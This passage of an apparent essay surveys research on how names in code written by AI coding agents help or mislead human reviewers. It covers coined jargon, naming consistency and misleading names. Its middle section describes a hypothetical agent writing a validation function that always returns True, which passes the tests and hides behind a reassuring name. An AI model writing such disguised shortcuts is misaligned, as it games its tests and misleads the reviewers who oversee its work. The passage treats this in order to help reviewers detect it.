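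How much a newcomer can guess from a compound depends on how its author built it. Deißenböck and Pizka allow only compounds whose last word gives the general category and whose earlier words narrow it down. A `lineCounter`, for example, is a kind of counter. Someone who has never heard the term "ghost order" can still tell that the code is handling some kind of order. "Couch potato" breaks the rule because it isn't a potato, and `ledger_anchor` breaks it because a sum of list prices isn't an anchor in any sense a newcomer would know.

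Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell, in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, describe a good name as an investment of attention. The programmer spends effort on it now, and later readers save effort if they meet the name often enough. The effort saved is most likely to exceed the effort spent when many parts of a program reuse the concept, and it may never do so in a script that someone runs once and deletes.

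*Natural command names and initial learning*, an early experiment with text-editing commands, suggests that a term doesn't have to be familiar to be learnable. Typists who had never used a computer spent two hours learning small editing systems. It made little difference whether the commands were words that other typists had often used for the same operations, but the typists had much less difficulty when operations that worked differently also had different names. This supports the defence of coining terms. However, the typists had only a few commands to learn and used them for two hours without a break, whereas a reviewer may meet a coined term once a fortnight among hundreds of others.

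The defence therefore holds only if readers can find the definition, the code uses the term for only one concept, and readers see it often enough to justify learning it.

A glossary is the usual answer to the first condition. *Quality Engineering for Agile and DevOps on the Cloud and Edge* (2023) advises teams to keep it small, with short, precise definitions of new terms only. *Shedding Light on Software Engineering-specific Metaphors and Idioms* (2023) recommends one for a project's figurative language, to help new developers settle in. Neither recommendation is backed by a test. In *Developing Shared Vocabulary System For Collaborative Software Engineering*, Lai, Johnson Britto and colleagues (2025) compared a group that learned a method for building a shared vocabulary with a group that worked as usual. The method slowed people down at first and later made documentation clearer and collaboration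 more efficient, as we would expect if a new term takes extra effort only while people learn it. But the researchers recruited whoever was available and guided the first group through its coding tasks, so the vocabulary may not explain the gain.

### One name for each concept

Deißenböck and Pizka's consistency rule covers the second condition. It requires a one-to-one match between concepts and names. A project can break the rule with synonyms (different names for one concept) or homonyms (one name for several concepts).

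| Concept | Name in the code | Problem | Consistent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | `accountNumber` in some places, `number` in others | Synonyms | `accountNumber` |
| An open file | `file` | Homonym | `file` |
| The name of a file | `file` | Homonym | `fileName` |
| Order total | `order_total` in some places, `ledger_anchor` in others | Synonyms | `order_total` |

Their second rule, conciseness, requires a name to be the exact name of the concept that the code implements, not of something more general, whatever the name's length. Taken literally, the rule could demand ever more specific names, such as their example `completePermutationByCascadedRecursion`. Their answer is to limit how many concepts a project distinguishes. By this reasoning, a coined term can require more than a new glossary entry, because readers may also have to learn how the new concept differs from similar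 ones.

Synonyms alone do limited harm. They give readers more to learn, and a search for one name misses the code that uses the other. Homonyms are worse because the reader has to work out which meaning applies, and the combination is worst of all. Suppose `file` and `path` can both mean the name of a file, and `path` can also mean a folder. A reader who has seen people use the two words interchangeably must now consider the folder when they meet `file` as well. In general, if C<sub>m</sub> is the set of concepts that a name m can stand for, the meanings to consider for a name n are

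M<sub>n</sub> = the union of C<sub>m</sub> over n and all its synonyms

Deißenböck and Pizka watched this happen in CloneDetective, a tool for finding duplicated code that twelve students built and modified. The program had two kinds of position, one counted from the start of all the code and one from the start of a file, and the students had used eight names for them, including `pos`, `apos`, `relpos` and `x`. Students who later added a feature could not tell which position a name meant and had to run the program in a debugger to find out.

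A second problem developed more slowly. The tool first compared code line by line, then switched to units of varying size, but almost every part of the program kept the name `line`. This did little damage for months because `line` and `unit` were synonyms. Then the students brought back line-by-line comparison as an option, which gave `line` two meanings. Within weeks people had given up on the old meanings and were choosing names arbitrarily. The program had only 13,000 lines, yet the clean-up took extensive work and was still unfinished when the paper came out. This is one student project, described by researchers who were proposing a remedy and did not measure the time lost. Still, it shows how a name can make extra work for readers repeatedly, and more of it as the code changes.

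Their remedy was an identifier dictionary, a tool that collects every name in a program and displays its description when a programmer points at it. It warns when the same name has two types, as `file` does in the table. They had not yet tested whether the tool helped. They also suggested treating a maintenance task that adds dozens of new names as suspicious, a rule that a team could apply to an agent's pull requests.

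Such faults are easy to find in working software. *Identifier Name Similarities* (Wong, Abe and colleagues, 2025) sorts similar names from five Java projects into seven categories. One category is synonyms, such as `db` and `conn` for the same kind of database connection. Another is the use of one name, such as `child`, for unrelated things. Depending on the project, between 13% and 91% of the examined identifiers fell into at least one category. A high share isn't necessarily bad, because one of the most common categories is the deliberate reuse of a name for the same thing. The researchers did not test whether anyone misread the names.

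Chen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming*, asked 57 research scientists how often names led them to misunderstandings or errors in code. Thirty-two answered "sometimes" and 18 "often". Asked to pick common problems from a list, 40 chose names that were too short or cryptic, 30 inconsistent conventions, 29 names that don't reflect their purpose and 25 names that are too similar. All the scientists worked at or near one university, and people who care about readable code were probably more likely to reply. The question also didn't separate brief confusion from wrong results. However, *Best Practices for Developing Computational and Data-Intensive (CDI) Applications* (2024) reports that some projects were carried out incorrectly when scientists and programmers used the same word with different meanings.

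### How rarely people choose the same word

Even in a perfectly consistent project, a newcomer has to find out which name the project uses. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. Their simulations suggested that a system that accepts only its designer's favourite word will fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations. They recommended letting users reach the same thing through many words.

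A developer who wants to change how the shop adds up orders faces the same problem. They will probably search the code for "total" or "sum", and neither search finds `ledger_anchor`. A project can follow both the advice to accept many words and the rule of one name per concept by using a single name in the code and listing the other words people are likely to search for in the glossary.

Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, repeated the test for code with 234 students and professional developers. Participants read short scenarios and named the variables, constants and functions that a program would need. Many read the scenario in Hebrew and chose names in English, so that the description would not supply the words. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of people who chose name i, then

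chance that two developers choose the same name = p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>² + p<sub>3</sub>² + …

Median agreement across 47 naming questions was 6.9%, with a range of about 2% to 65%. The highest figure came from a question about a maze, where 28 of 35 people gave the same name. The formula slightly overstates agreement because it counts each answer as matching itself. For a question with 45 answers, which is typical of the survey, correcting for this would reduce 6.9% to about 5%.

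The same developers usually understood each other's names. When Feitelson and colleagues asked what `arrangeFilesByName` does, 98 of 100 people said it sorts files. The names vary mainly because people combine similar ideas in different words and orders. Developers naming the largest number of benefits a customer could earn in a month chose names such as `max_benefits`, `max_benefits_per_month` and `monthly_benefit_limit`, any of which would be acceptable.

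Reviewers should therefore expect an agent's names to differ from their own and not object for that reason alone, since another person's names would differ more than nine times in ten. A name is a problem when readers can't tell what it means or get the wrong meaning, which can happen even with plain words. Asked about `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 people thought that it calculates a worker's wages and 36 thought that it transfers the money. If it transfers the money, a reviewer who thinks it only calculates wages might approve code that calls `pay` once to display the amount and again to record it, which would pay the worker twice. Asked about `resize(factor)` for an image, 30% said specifically that it enlarges the image and three people said that it shrinks it.

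All these names used ordinary words for the situation at hand. Feitelson and colleagues did not test terms like `ledger_anchor`, so the good results for understanding can't be extended to them.

### What newcomers have to learn

If unfamiliar vocabulary makes work much harder, the effect should be greatest for people who have just joined a project. *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998), based on interviews with four newcomers, compares joining a team to moving to a country with its own customs and "sometimes a new language". Mike Pope, a technical editor at Microsoft, recalls a new colleague who came by after every meeting with a list of the terms and acronyms she had not understood.

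For *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had joined projects at IBM. On the first day, a team member told one of them that the product provides "services". The newcomer knew the word but only later connected it with the particular Java interface that the team meant. The newcomer thought the explanation would have helped more a week or two later, after seeing some of the code. A glossary read on the first day could fail in the same way, which is a reason to put a definition next to the code that uses the term.

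Two studies at Microsoft examined newcomers' progress on a larger scale. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues used records from eight product groups to measure how long new developers took to make their first contribution and to match the typical output of existing staff. They kept the times confidential. In a survey of 411 developers with 6 to 13 months at the company, about two thirds of those who answered the question said poor documentation delayed their first contribution. In *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) cite earlier findings that settling in can take over six months. The 32 developers they interviewed learned mostly through their tasks, with documentation and mentors as the main sources of help.

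None of these studies isolates the effect of naming. Rastogi and colleagues asked about documentation, access permissions, old code and several other causes of delay, but not about names. Newcomers have to learn the tools, the product and their colleagues' roles at the same time, so we can't tell from a six-month settling-in period how many hours the vocabulary takes. The studies do show that people get past an unfamiliar term mostly by asking someone.

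### When an agent coined the term

Someone on the team usually knows what a colleague's invented term means, but when an agent invents one, there may be nobody to ask once the session has ended. The developer who ran the session may not have read the code closely. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes an experiment in which 69 people did one coding task with AI tools and another without, then answered questions about their code. The median share of correct answers was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. The drop was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the code worked the way it did. None of the questions were about names, but why something is called a `ledger_anchor` is the same kind of question.

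People have always had to work with code whose authors are gone. When this happened to the newcomers Dagenais and colleagues interviewed, they searched old bug reports and the project's history, which worked if someone had recorded the reasons for a change. A team could save the agent's session for the same purpose. It could also ask another agent to infer the term's meaning from the code, but the answer would be a guess that someone may have to check.

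Separate sessions might also coin different terms for one concept, just as separate people do. However, there is some evidence that AI tools make names more alike. Lee and colleagues had 12 computer science students name parts of Java programs with and without suggestions from an older version of Copilot. With the suggestions, most students chose `Movable` for a game character that moves one square at a time. Without them, the names ranged from the unhelpful `Move` to the very informative `TakesSingleStep`.

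The researchers measured this spread as entropy, where each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely names. Average entropy was 1.04 bits higher without Copilot, equivalent to choosing from about twice as many equally likely names. Predictable names would reduce synonyms and give newcomers less to learn. But the tasks were short and separate, so local jargon had no time to develop, and people could reject the names Copilot suggested.

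A team of people adds terms slowly enough for its members to pick them up in conversation, but an agent may add them too quickly for that. If an agent adds 20 terms a week and each takes three minutes to learn, every reviewer must spend an hour a week learning them. Reviewers who fall behind will meet new terms defined using earlier ones they never learned.

### How many uses repay a new term

A rough calculation shows when a coined term saves its readers time. Suppose it replaces a longer description, as "ghost order" does, and let

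- L be the minutes a reader needs to learn the term,
- D the minutes somebody spends writing a definition,
- N the number of readers,
- s the minutes a reader saves each time they meet the term afterwards,
- p the chance that they have forgotten it by then, and
- r the minutes they need to look it up again.

The term breaks even when each reader has met it u times after learning it, where

u = (L + D/N) / (s − p × r)

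The table assumes that a reader saves 15 seconds per use (s = 0.25) and that a definition takes ten minutes to write. With a definition, learning the term takes three minutes and looking it up again takes one. Without a definition, readers have to trace the code, which takes ten minutes the first time and five minutes after that.

| Term | Readers | Chance of forgetting | Uses needed per reader |
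|---|---|---|---|
| Defined | 5 | 0% | 20 |
| Defined | 50 | 0% | 13 |
| Defined | 5 | 10% | 34 |
| Defined | 5 | 25% | Never breaks even |
| Undefined | 5 | 0% | 40 |
| Undefined | 5 | 10% | Never breaks even |

These inputs are guesses, since nobody appears to have measured them for real projects, but some of the conclusions don't depend on the exact values. Having more readers helps only a little, because each has to learn the term and only the effort of writing the definition is shared. Staff turnover makes this worse, because every new hire has to learn the term too. New hires made up 49% of the developers in one of the product groups that Rastogi and colleagues studied.

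How often readers forget the term matters more. A term can break even only if p is smaller than s/r, which here means that readers forget a defined term less than 25% of the time and an undefined one less than 5% of the time. Above those limits, looking the term up cancels the saving at every review. Putting the definition beside the code lowers r, which helps occasional readers most.

An invented term is worth learning only if using it saves effort. "Ghost order" replaces a whole clause, but `ledger_anchor` replaces `order_total`, which is shorter and needs no explanation. For `ledger_anchor`, s is zero at best, so no amount of use would make up for the effort of learning it.

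Misunderstandings can also cancel out the time saved. If one use in 200 leads to a mistake that takes an hour to fix, that adds an average of 0.3 minutes per use, more than the 0.25 minutes saved. A reader who guesses at a term instead of looking it up spends no time learning it but is more likely to make that mistake.

In short-lived code, a term is even less likely to be used enough to justify learning it. Among the agent-written functions and classes that Pham and Ghaleb saw removed, the median lifetime was three days. Each reader would have to see the term about seven times a day to reach 20 uses in that time. A term can outlive the function that introduced it, but only if other code already uses it.

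## Do plausible but false names hide shortcuts better than strange ones?

One view, almost the opposite of the complaint about invented terms, is that the names to worry about are ordinary, fluent ones that don't fit the code. A reader may spend minutes looking up a strange name like `ledger_anchor`, but that time isn't entirely wasted, because they have to read the code behind it to find out what it means. `amount_paid` looks like exactly the right value for the refund check, so a reader has no reason to look it up and can read on past a fault.

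### A validation function that never fails

The danger is easiest to see in a deceptive shortcut. Suppose the shop asks an agent to block any order whose item prices don't add up to its total, and the agent writes this function:

```
def validate_totals(order):
    if sum(order.item_prices) != order.total:
        log("totals differ")
    return True
```

The payment code calls `validate_totals` and charges the customer only if it returns `True`. The function compares the two totals and records any mismatch, but it always returns `True`. The shop therefore charges every customer, and tests that use only correct orders will pass.

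A reviewer who starts with the payment code sees that the shop charges a customer only if `validate_totals` succeeds, which is what the shop asked for, so they may never open the function. If the agent had called it `ledger_gate`, the reviewer could not tell from the payment code whether it met the request, and a careful reviewer would open the function and see the last line. An accurate name would be better than either. If the payment code charged customers whenever `log_total_mismatch` succeeded, the reviewer could see the mistake from the payment code alone.

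The argument assumes that people believe plausible names without checking them, and that strange names make people check. There is some evidence for the first assumption but very little for the second.

### Reading the name before the code

Avidan and Feitelson wanted to know how much variable names help, and whether parameters (a function's inputs) matter more than local variables (which a function creates for its own use). They did not set out to study misleading names. They asked nine professional developers to explain what six Java functions did without running them. The developers were all men from one division of a large technology company in Israel, with 3 to 20 years of work experience. The functions were 15 to 30 lines long and came from popular open-source libraries. The researchers hid the functions' names.

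For some functions, a developer saw the original variable names from the start. For others, they first saw single letters and explained the function when they felt ready, or after ten minutes. They then saw the real names of either the parameters or the local variables, tried again, and then saw the rest. The researchers measured the time to the first correct explanation.

| Function | Minutes, original names | Minutes, letters first | Failures with original names |
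|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 | 7–19 | None |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 | 12.5–22 | None |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 | 15–18 | None |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 | None |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 | 8–12 | 2 of 4 wrong |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Similar | Similar | 1 wrong, 1 gave up |

The original names saved significant time on `reverse`, `indexOfAny` and `substringsBetween`. On `repeat`, everyone who began with letters as names read the documentation of an unfamiliar system function in the code, while those with the original names hardly looked at it. Skipping the documentation did no harm because the names were roughly right, but a reader with false names would presumably skip it too.

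All the failures came from developers who had the original names from the start. `replaceChars` swaps individual characters, such as turning every "a" into "x" and every "b" into "y". Four developers saw its inputs, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, from the start. Three of them thought it replaced one piece of text with another, and two never changed their minds. `abbreviateMiddle` shortens a text by replacing its middle. One of its variables, `targetSting` (misspelled in the original code), sounds like a piece of text but holds a number. Another is called `length`, which led developers to ask "length of what?"

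Avidan and Feitelson conclude that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones, but they base this on only four failures, and their experiment did not quite compare the two. The developers who began with letters also saw the real names later, and on `replaceChars` they got the answer right after seeing only the first set of real names. The names that misled others did not mislead them, probably because they had already worked through the code. The danger may therefore come less from the name itself than from reading it before the code, as a reviewer does when they come across `validate_totals` in the payment code.

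A name can pass Deißenböck and Pizka's test of correctness and still mislead a newcomer, as the names in `replaceChars` did. They refer to characters, and the function replaces characters. But the researchers suggest that "chars" and "string" can look like synonyms to people whose first language isn't English, and the inputs' declared type, `String`, encouraged the mistake.

Developers considered parameter names more helpful than local variable names in 79% of cases. Nobody who began with letters in place of names understood `reverse` or `indexOfAny` until they had seen the parameters' names. Parameters come first, and programmers may choose their names more carefully. Readers can also often work out what a local variable means from the line that computes it, but a parameter's value comes from elsewhere. For the same reason, a false parameter name is probably harder to catch than a false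 local one, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers hid function names, so the experiment also provides no evidence about names like `validate_totals`.

### When a machine supplies the wrong name

Security research offers a closer parallel to agent-written code. People who analyse malicious software often have only the compiled program, so they use a decompiler to reconstruct readable code. Compiling usually discards the original names, so the decompiler fills in labels such as `a1` and `v5`. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people understand this code better when DIRTY, a machine-learning tool, predicts more meaningful names and types.

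The 40 participants, 30 of them students, all had some experience of this kind of analysis. They answered two questions about each of four functions, which were at most 50 lines long. For each function, a participant saw either the plain decompiler output or DIRTY's version, chosen at random.

DIRTY made no significant difference to accuracy or speed overall, but the odds of a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 40% lower to 45% higher with DIRTY than without it. Participants still strongly preferred its names to the decompiler's.

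The average combines good and bad predictions. In one function, DIRTY gave a text input a sensible name and type, and participants did better on questions about that function. In another, it named a variable `ret`, a common abbreviation for a return value, although the function never returns that variable. On one question about this second function, participants who saw DIRTY's names took over three and a half minutes longer to reach the right answer.

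The clearest failure involved a function that goes through a tree data structure and runs a second function on each item. Participants had to match three inputs to their purposes. DIRTY correctly predicted that one input would be a function and chose the name `cmp`, short for "compare", but gave the name to the wrong input. Almost everyone with the plain output answered correctly, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's labels were wrong (p = 0.011).

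Participants who answered correctly explained that they had looked at how the code used each input and seen that it called `e`, so `e` had to be the function. One wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use". Those who answered incorrectly had trusted the labels, and one wrote that "the main giveaway is the naming". Across all the tasks, people who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than people who answered correctly did (p = 0.025).

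On this question, people did far better with meaningless names than with plausible false ones, but DIRTY had replaced the types as well as the names. The plain output correctly declared the type of `a2` as a function, which almost gave the answer away. This was also only one of eight questions. Still, the explanations make a fluke unlikely, and they show that experienced people accepted a machine's label that a nearby line contradicted. In the obfuscation experiment, by contrast, names that obviously didn't belong lowered accuracy only slightly.

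### Mismatches that readers notice

Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015), in *Linguistic antipatterns*, catalogue recurring mismatches between what code does and what its names or comments suggest. They examined three Java projects and identified 17 types in six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| A function does more than its name suggests | `isValid` returns one of three numbers instead of true or false |
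| A function does less | `getMethodBodies` returns nothing |
| A function does the opposite | The comment on `isNavigateForwardEnabled` describes going back |
| A variable holds more than its name suggests | `target` holds a list of targets |
| A variable holds less | `stats` holds a single true-or-false value |
| A variable holds the opposite | The comment on `INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT` describes what to exclude |

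One type, which resembles the shop's faulty check, covers functions with names such as "validate" or "check" that neither return the result of the check nor document how to find it. The researchers' detection tool flagged 621 of the 896 validation functions it examined, or 69%. In an earlier evaluation only about 72% of the tool's warnings were right, and some of the flagged functions may work properly, for example by stopping the program when a check fails. Even so, a reviewer evidently can't assume that a function called "validate" returns a result. The tool might well miss `validate_totals` because that function does return a result, even though the result is always the same.

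Thirty developers who were new to the code, most of them graduate students, judged the mismatches to be poor practice 69% of the time, compared with 51% for 14 developers who worked on the projects. Arnaoudova and colleagues think people familiar with the code get used to some of the mismatches, which would leave newcomers most exposed to them. Three of the newcomers misread `isValid`, assuming it had only two possible results. But most of this evidence is opinion, and developers' opinions about abbreviations were a poor guide to how many faults they fixed.

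In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers’ Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues tested whether such mismatches make defects harder to find. They asked 25 students to search three Java functions of 30 to 40 lines, each with one semantic defect planted in it. A headband measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain as a sign of mental effort, and an eye tracker recorded where the students looked.

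| Version of the code | Students who found the defect |
|---|---|
| Clean | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| With linguistic antipatterns | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| With poor structure and layout | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| With both | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The ten-point drop in the detection rate with antipatterns has a margin of error of about 31 points, so it is hardly evidence of an effect. Even the 35-point drop with both kinds of fault could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

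Mental effort rose more clearly and was significantly higher with antipatterns than with clean code (p = 0.005), most of all on the affected identifiers but also on the rest of the function. The students probably noticed that something was wrong. The researchers had altered comments as well as names, and some of the contradictions were conspicuous. One function had "First" in its name and a comment about finding the last match. Six students searched for a condition that a comment described but the code did not contain.

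A false name that fits the code around it gives the reader no such warning. One student noticed a misleading plural only after the researchers pointed it out, and then realised it had been confusing throughout the task. Four others showed less mental effort on code with both kinds of fault than on clean code, and none of them found the defect. They may have given up early, but Fakhoury and colleagues concluded from their answers that the altered code had misled them. If so, reviewers can find code easy to read and still be misled by a plausible false name.

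### Judging a check that a machine wrote

A reviewer who does open `validate_totals` has to decide whether the check is right. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a similar decision in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge whether assertions written by an older OpenAI model were correct. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion about its result.

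The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion about it failed whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error.

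Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions and ten are wrong. At these rates, a reviewer would accept about 67 of the correct ones and five of the wrong ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, down from 10% before the review, and the reviewer would feel sure of them.

Programmers also took longer to catch an error than to miss one, averaging 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they made the same kind of judgement. Most of the time they formed an expectation from the description or comment and then looked for confirmation in the code. They usually tried an example that might break the assertion only when they already suspected a problem. A reassuring name could prevent that suspicion, so a reviewer might not try the example that would reveal the fault.

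The errors in this study, however, were the opposite of the one in `validate_totals`. Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it could reject a right result, whereas `validate_totals` accepts wrong ones. By their definition, a check that hardly ever fails is correct but incomplete. The programmers also rated completeness, and their ratings correlated at 0.18 with the assertions' measured ability to catch bugs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger checks from weaker ones, but the correlation is weak. A reviewer who judged completeness no better than these programmers would often accept a check that is too lenient.

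The study varied the plain-English comments that accompanied the assertions, not the names. Comments did not help overall, even when they were exact. When a comment left out part of the condition, the programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). Confidence was higher with an incomplete comment (4.25) than with no comment (3.99, p = 0.005). A name like `validate_totals` resembles an incomplete comment because it identifies what is checked but not what happens when the check fails.

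Comments can also affect how much of an AI's code people use. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 people to solve a JavaScript problem on their own and then revise their answer using a solution from ChatGPT. People whose ChatGPT solution included comments submitted code more similar to it (p = 0.027) than people who received one without comments, and the comments influenced more experienced programmers just as much. The similarity measure ignored comments, so copied comments don't explain the difference. But every ChatGPT solution was correct, so it was sensible to borrow from them. The result does not show that comments, let alone names, would make people more likely to accept a faulty solution.

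### Intent and effect

A reader can't tell from the name `validate_totals` why the function always returns `True`. The agent may have written it that way to pass a test, or because the shop seemed to need only a log entry. A developer may have stopped it from returning `False` during an outage and forgotten to change it back. The payment code looks equally safe in every case.

Most of the misleading names in these studies probably had innocent origins. Arnaoudova and colleagues asked developers how mismatches had arisen in code they knew. The most common answer, given eight times, was that the code had changed after someone chose the name. Developers cited a design decision or personal preference seven times, a lack of thought five times and reused code twice. DIRTY swapped two labels because it predicted badly. Training that rewards a model for persuading its evaluators could likewise lead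 to false names without any plan to deceive.

To find the fault, the reviewer has to compare the name with the code, whatever the author intended. Intent matters more afterward. If an agent knowingly disguised one shortcut, the team should re-examine its other changes, whereas a setting left over from an outage may need only one repair.

### Whether a strange name is safer

None of these experiments planted a deceptive shortcut under different names and counted how many reviewers caught it. The users in the DIRTY study answered questions about working code, so they had no faults to find. The students in Fakhoury's study looked for a fault, but it was an ordinary bug. The studies make it plausible that a false name that fits its surroundings is worse than a meaningless one, at least for someone who reads the name first, but none of them used an invented term like `ledger_gate`.

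The comparison depends on how many reviewers open the function because its name is strange. Suppose that half of the reviewers who open the shop's function notice the last line. If 20% open it when its name is `validate_totals` and 60% when it is `ledger_gate`, the strange name raises the detection rate from 10% to 30%. But a strange name can serve as a warning only if such names are rare, because reviewers of a change with 40 invented terms may soon stop looking them up. If only 20% still open the function, the strange name has no advantage, and reviewers have spent time on the other 39 terms that they could have spent checking the code.

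Reviewers can more reliably expose the fault, whatever the function is called, by giving it an order whose prices don't add up and seeing whether the payment goes ahead. They can also check whether the change's tests include such an order. If not, the tests provide no evidence that the function can reject one. When a name suggests a safeguard, it is worth reading the function to see what happens when the condition is not met.

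Avidan and Feitelson recommend that reviewers check that they all interpret a name the same way, and that teams record bad names as defects. Their results also suggest reading an important function with its name covered and describing what it does before looking at the name. Someone who did this with the shop's function would say that it logs a difference and always returns `True`, and would be surprised to see "validate" in its name.

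## Can models be trained to choose names that people understand?

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring attempts at a task more likely. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training on automatically checkable results as the dominant method, and reports that scores for code have usually come from tests and compiler messages. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that rewards for code generation have functional correctness in common. An agent can score well on these measures without learning which names people understand.

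### Why names don't affect a test score

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, define the usual reward as the share of tests that a program passes. For a program y and T tests,

test reward(y) = number of tests that y passes / T

Renaming that preserves a program's behaviour doesn't change any test results, so the original and the renamed copy receive the same reward. If the shop has 20 tests that all use full-price orders, the faulty refund check passes every test under any of the five sets of names and receives the maximum reward of 1. The agent does have to match any names that the tests use, such as the name of the function they call.

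This equality applies to finished programs, but while a model is still writing, the names it has already chosen influence what it writes next. Shen and colleagues saw this when a false function name led a model to compute the wrong thing. Test-based training may therefore favour names that help the model finish its own code. People might understand those names too, but a name like `ledger_anchor` could work well for the model that just coined it and still be unclear to people.

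To reward good names directly, developers can add a second term:

reward = test reward + w × naming score

If the naming score runs from 0 to 1, the weight w determines how much correctness a model can lose for better names and still increase its reward. With 20 tests, each test is worth 0.05. If w is 0.2, raising the naming score from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.06 to the reward, which more than offsets one more failed test. If w is below 0.05, even a perfect naming score can't offset a failed test. Developers can also prevent this trade-off by counting the naming score only when the program passes every test.

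A small weight doesn't guarantee a small influence, however. Ouyang and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that has the model write several programs for the same task and compares each program's reward with the group's average. It usually also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, as it did for two of their four models. If every program in the group passes every test, the test rewards cancel out. For a program with naming score q<sub>i</sub>, in a group whose naming scores have mean q̄ and standard deviation s, the training signal is

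(w × q<sub>i</sub> − w × q̄) / (w × s) = (q<sub>i</sub> − q̄) / s

The weight w cancels out, so on tasks that the model always solves, training pushes towards a high naming score just as hard when w is 0.01 as when it is 0.2. A badly designed score could therefore shape a capable agent's naming habits with almost nothing to counteract it, and choosing a small weight would not prevent this.

### Asking for better names

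The simplest approach is to give the model instructions without retraining it. Many teams already keep a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session. They could add instructions to take names from the project's glossary and define any new term where it first appears.

Ye and colleagues based some of their prompts on advice for writing these files, and found that a style description made code more readable but that prompts had a limited effect overall. Kadam's results in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) are less encouraging. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, then tested ten techniques on four models, with the same number of model calls for each technique. With one call, instructions to write good code increased the number of maintainability problems that an automatic checker found in every model's code. The code's complexity and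 its ratings from AI judges hardly changed. These measures cover much more than names, so the instructions may still have improved the names.

Kadam also describes SlopCodeBench, a test in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Explicit guidance about quality made the first versions less wordy and better structured, but the programs then deteriorated as fast as those written without it. If naming follows the same pattern, an instruction file would improve the names an agent chooses early, but local jargon would still build up during a long session.

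A team could instead have a model rename identifiers after the code works. A model that has not seen the original session is in much the same position as a newcomer. The team can have a program confirm that only names have changed, then rerun the tests. Limiting the changes to names is useful because agents asked to tidy code may harm it in other ways. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) cites a study that found that changes agents made to improve readability often worsened traditional measures of code quality.

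Silva, Maia and Dantas (2025), in *Do LLMs Suggest Consistent Identifiers?*, tested how well models rename identifiers. They found 320 identifiers that developers had improved in pull requests devoted to naming, with a second person involved in each review. They gave ChatGPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder the code with the old name and asked each for five alternatives. ChatGPT did best on Python, where one of its five suggestions exactly matched the developers' choice up to 16.2% of the time. In up to 65.1% of cases, a suggestion was close in meaning to the developers' choice, according to a program that compares the meanings of phrases. The best figures for Java were 14.5% and 52%.

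An exact-match rate of 16% is better than it sounds, since Feitelson and colleagues found that two developers typically choose the same name only about 7% of the time. But the old name often contained most of the new one. In one pull request, the developer had only changed `mNumSuccess` to `mNumSuccesses`. The models also had five attempts, and the experiment scored whichever suggestion was closest to the developers' choice, whereas a real renaming tool would have to pick one without knowing that choice.

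Choosing well among candidates may matter as much as the method that produces them. When Kadam allowed four or more calls, generating several programs and keeping the one a ranking program scored highest generally matched or beat prompting, planning and self-correction on measures the ranking did not use. In a wider comparison of 66 published techniques on one model, only one clearly beat this approach on the technique's own main target, and that result could easily have happened by chance. A new naming method should therefore have to beat the best of several ordinary attempts.

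### Training on names that people chose

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired output, can change its default behavior without an instruction in every session. In *Neural Variable Name Repair*, Bagade, Baraya and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, to name variables. They took about 31,000 C++ functions from public projects, replaced one variable's name in each with a placeholder, and trained the model to supply the original. They trained only a small set of added weights and left the existing ones unchanged.

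They then added a ranking step. The fine-tuned model proposed ten names, and a second system converted each name and the code around the placeholder into lists of numbers. This system had been trained to produce similar lists for a piece of code and its original name. It ranked the candidates by how similar their lists were to the code's list, marked down names already used nearby, and slightly favoured short ones.

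| Method | Exact match | Match in top five | Similarity in meaning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 6.1% | 10.2% | 37.4 |
| Instruction and three examples | 10.4% | 18.9% | 49.5 |
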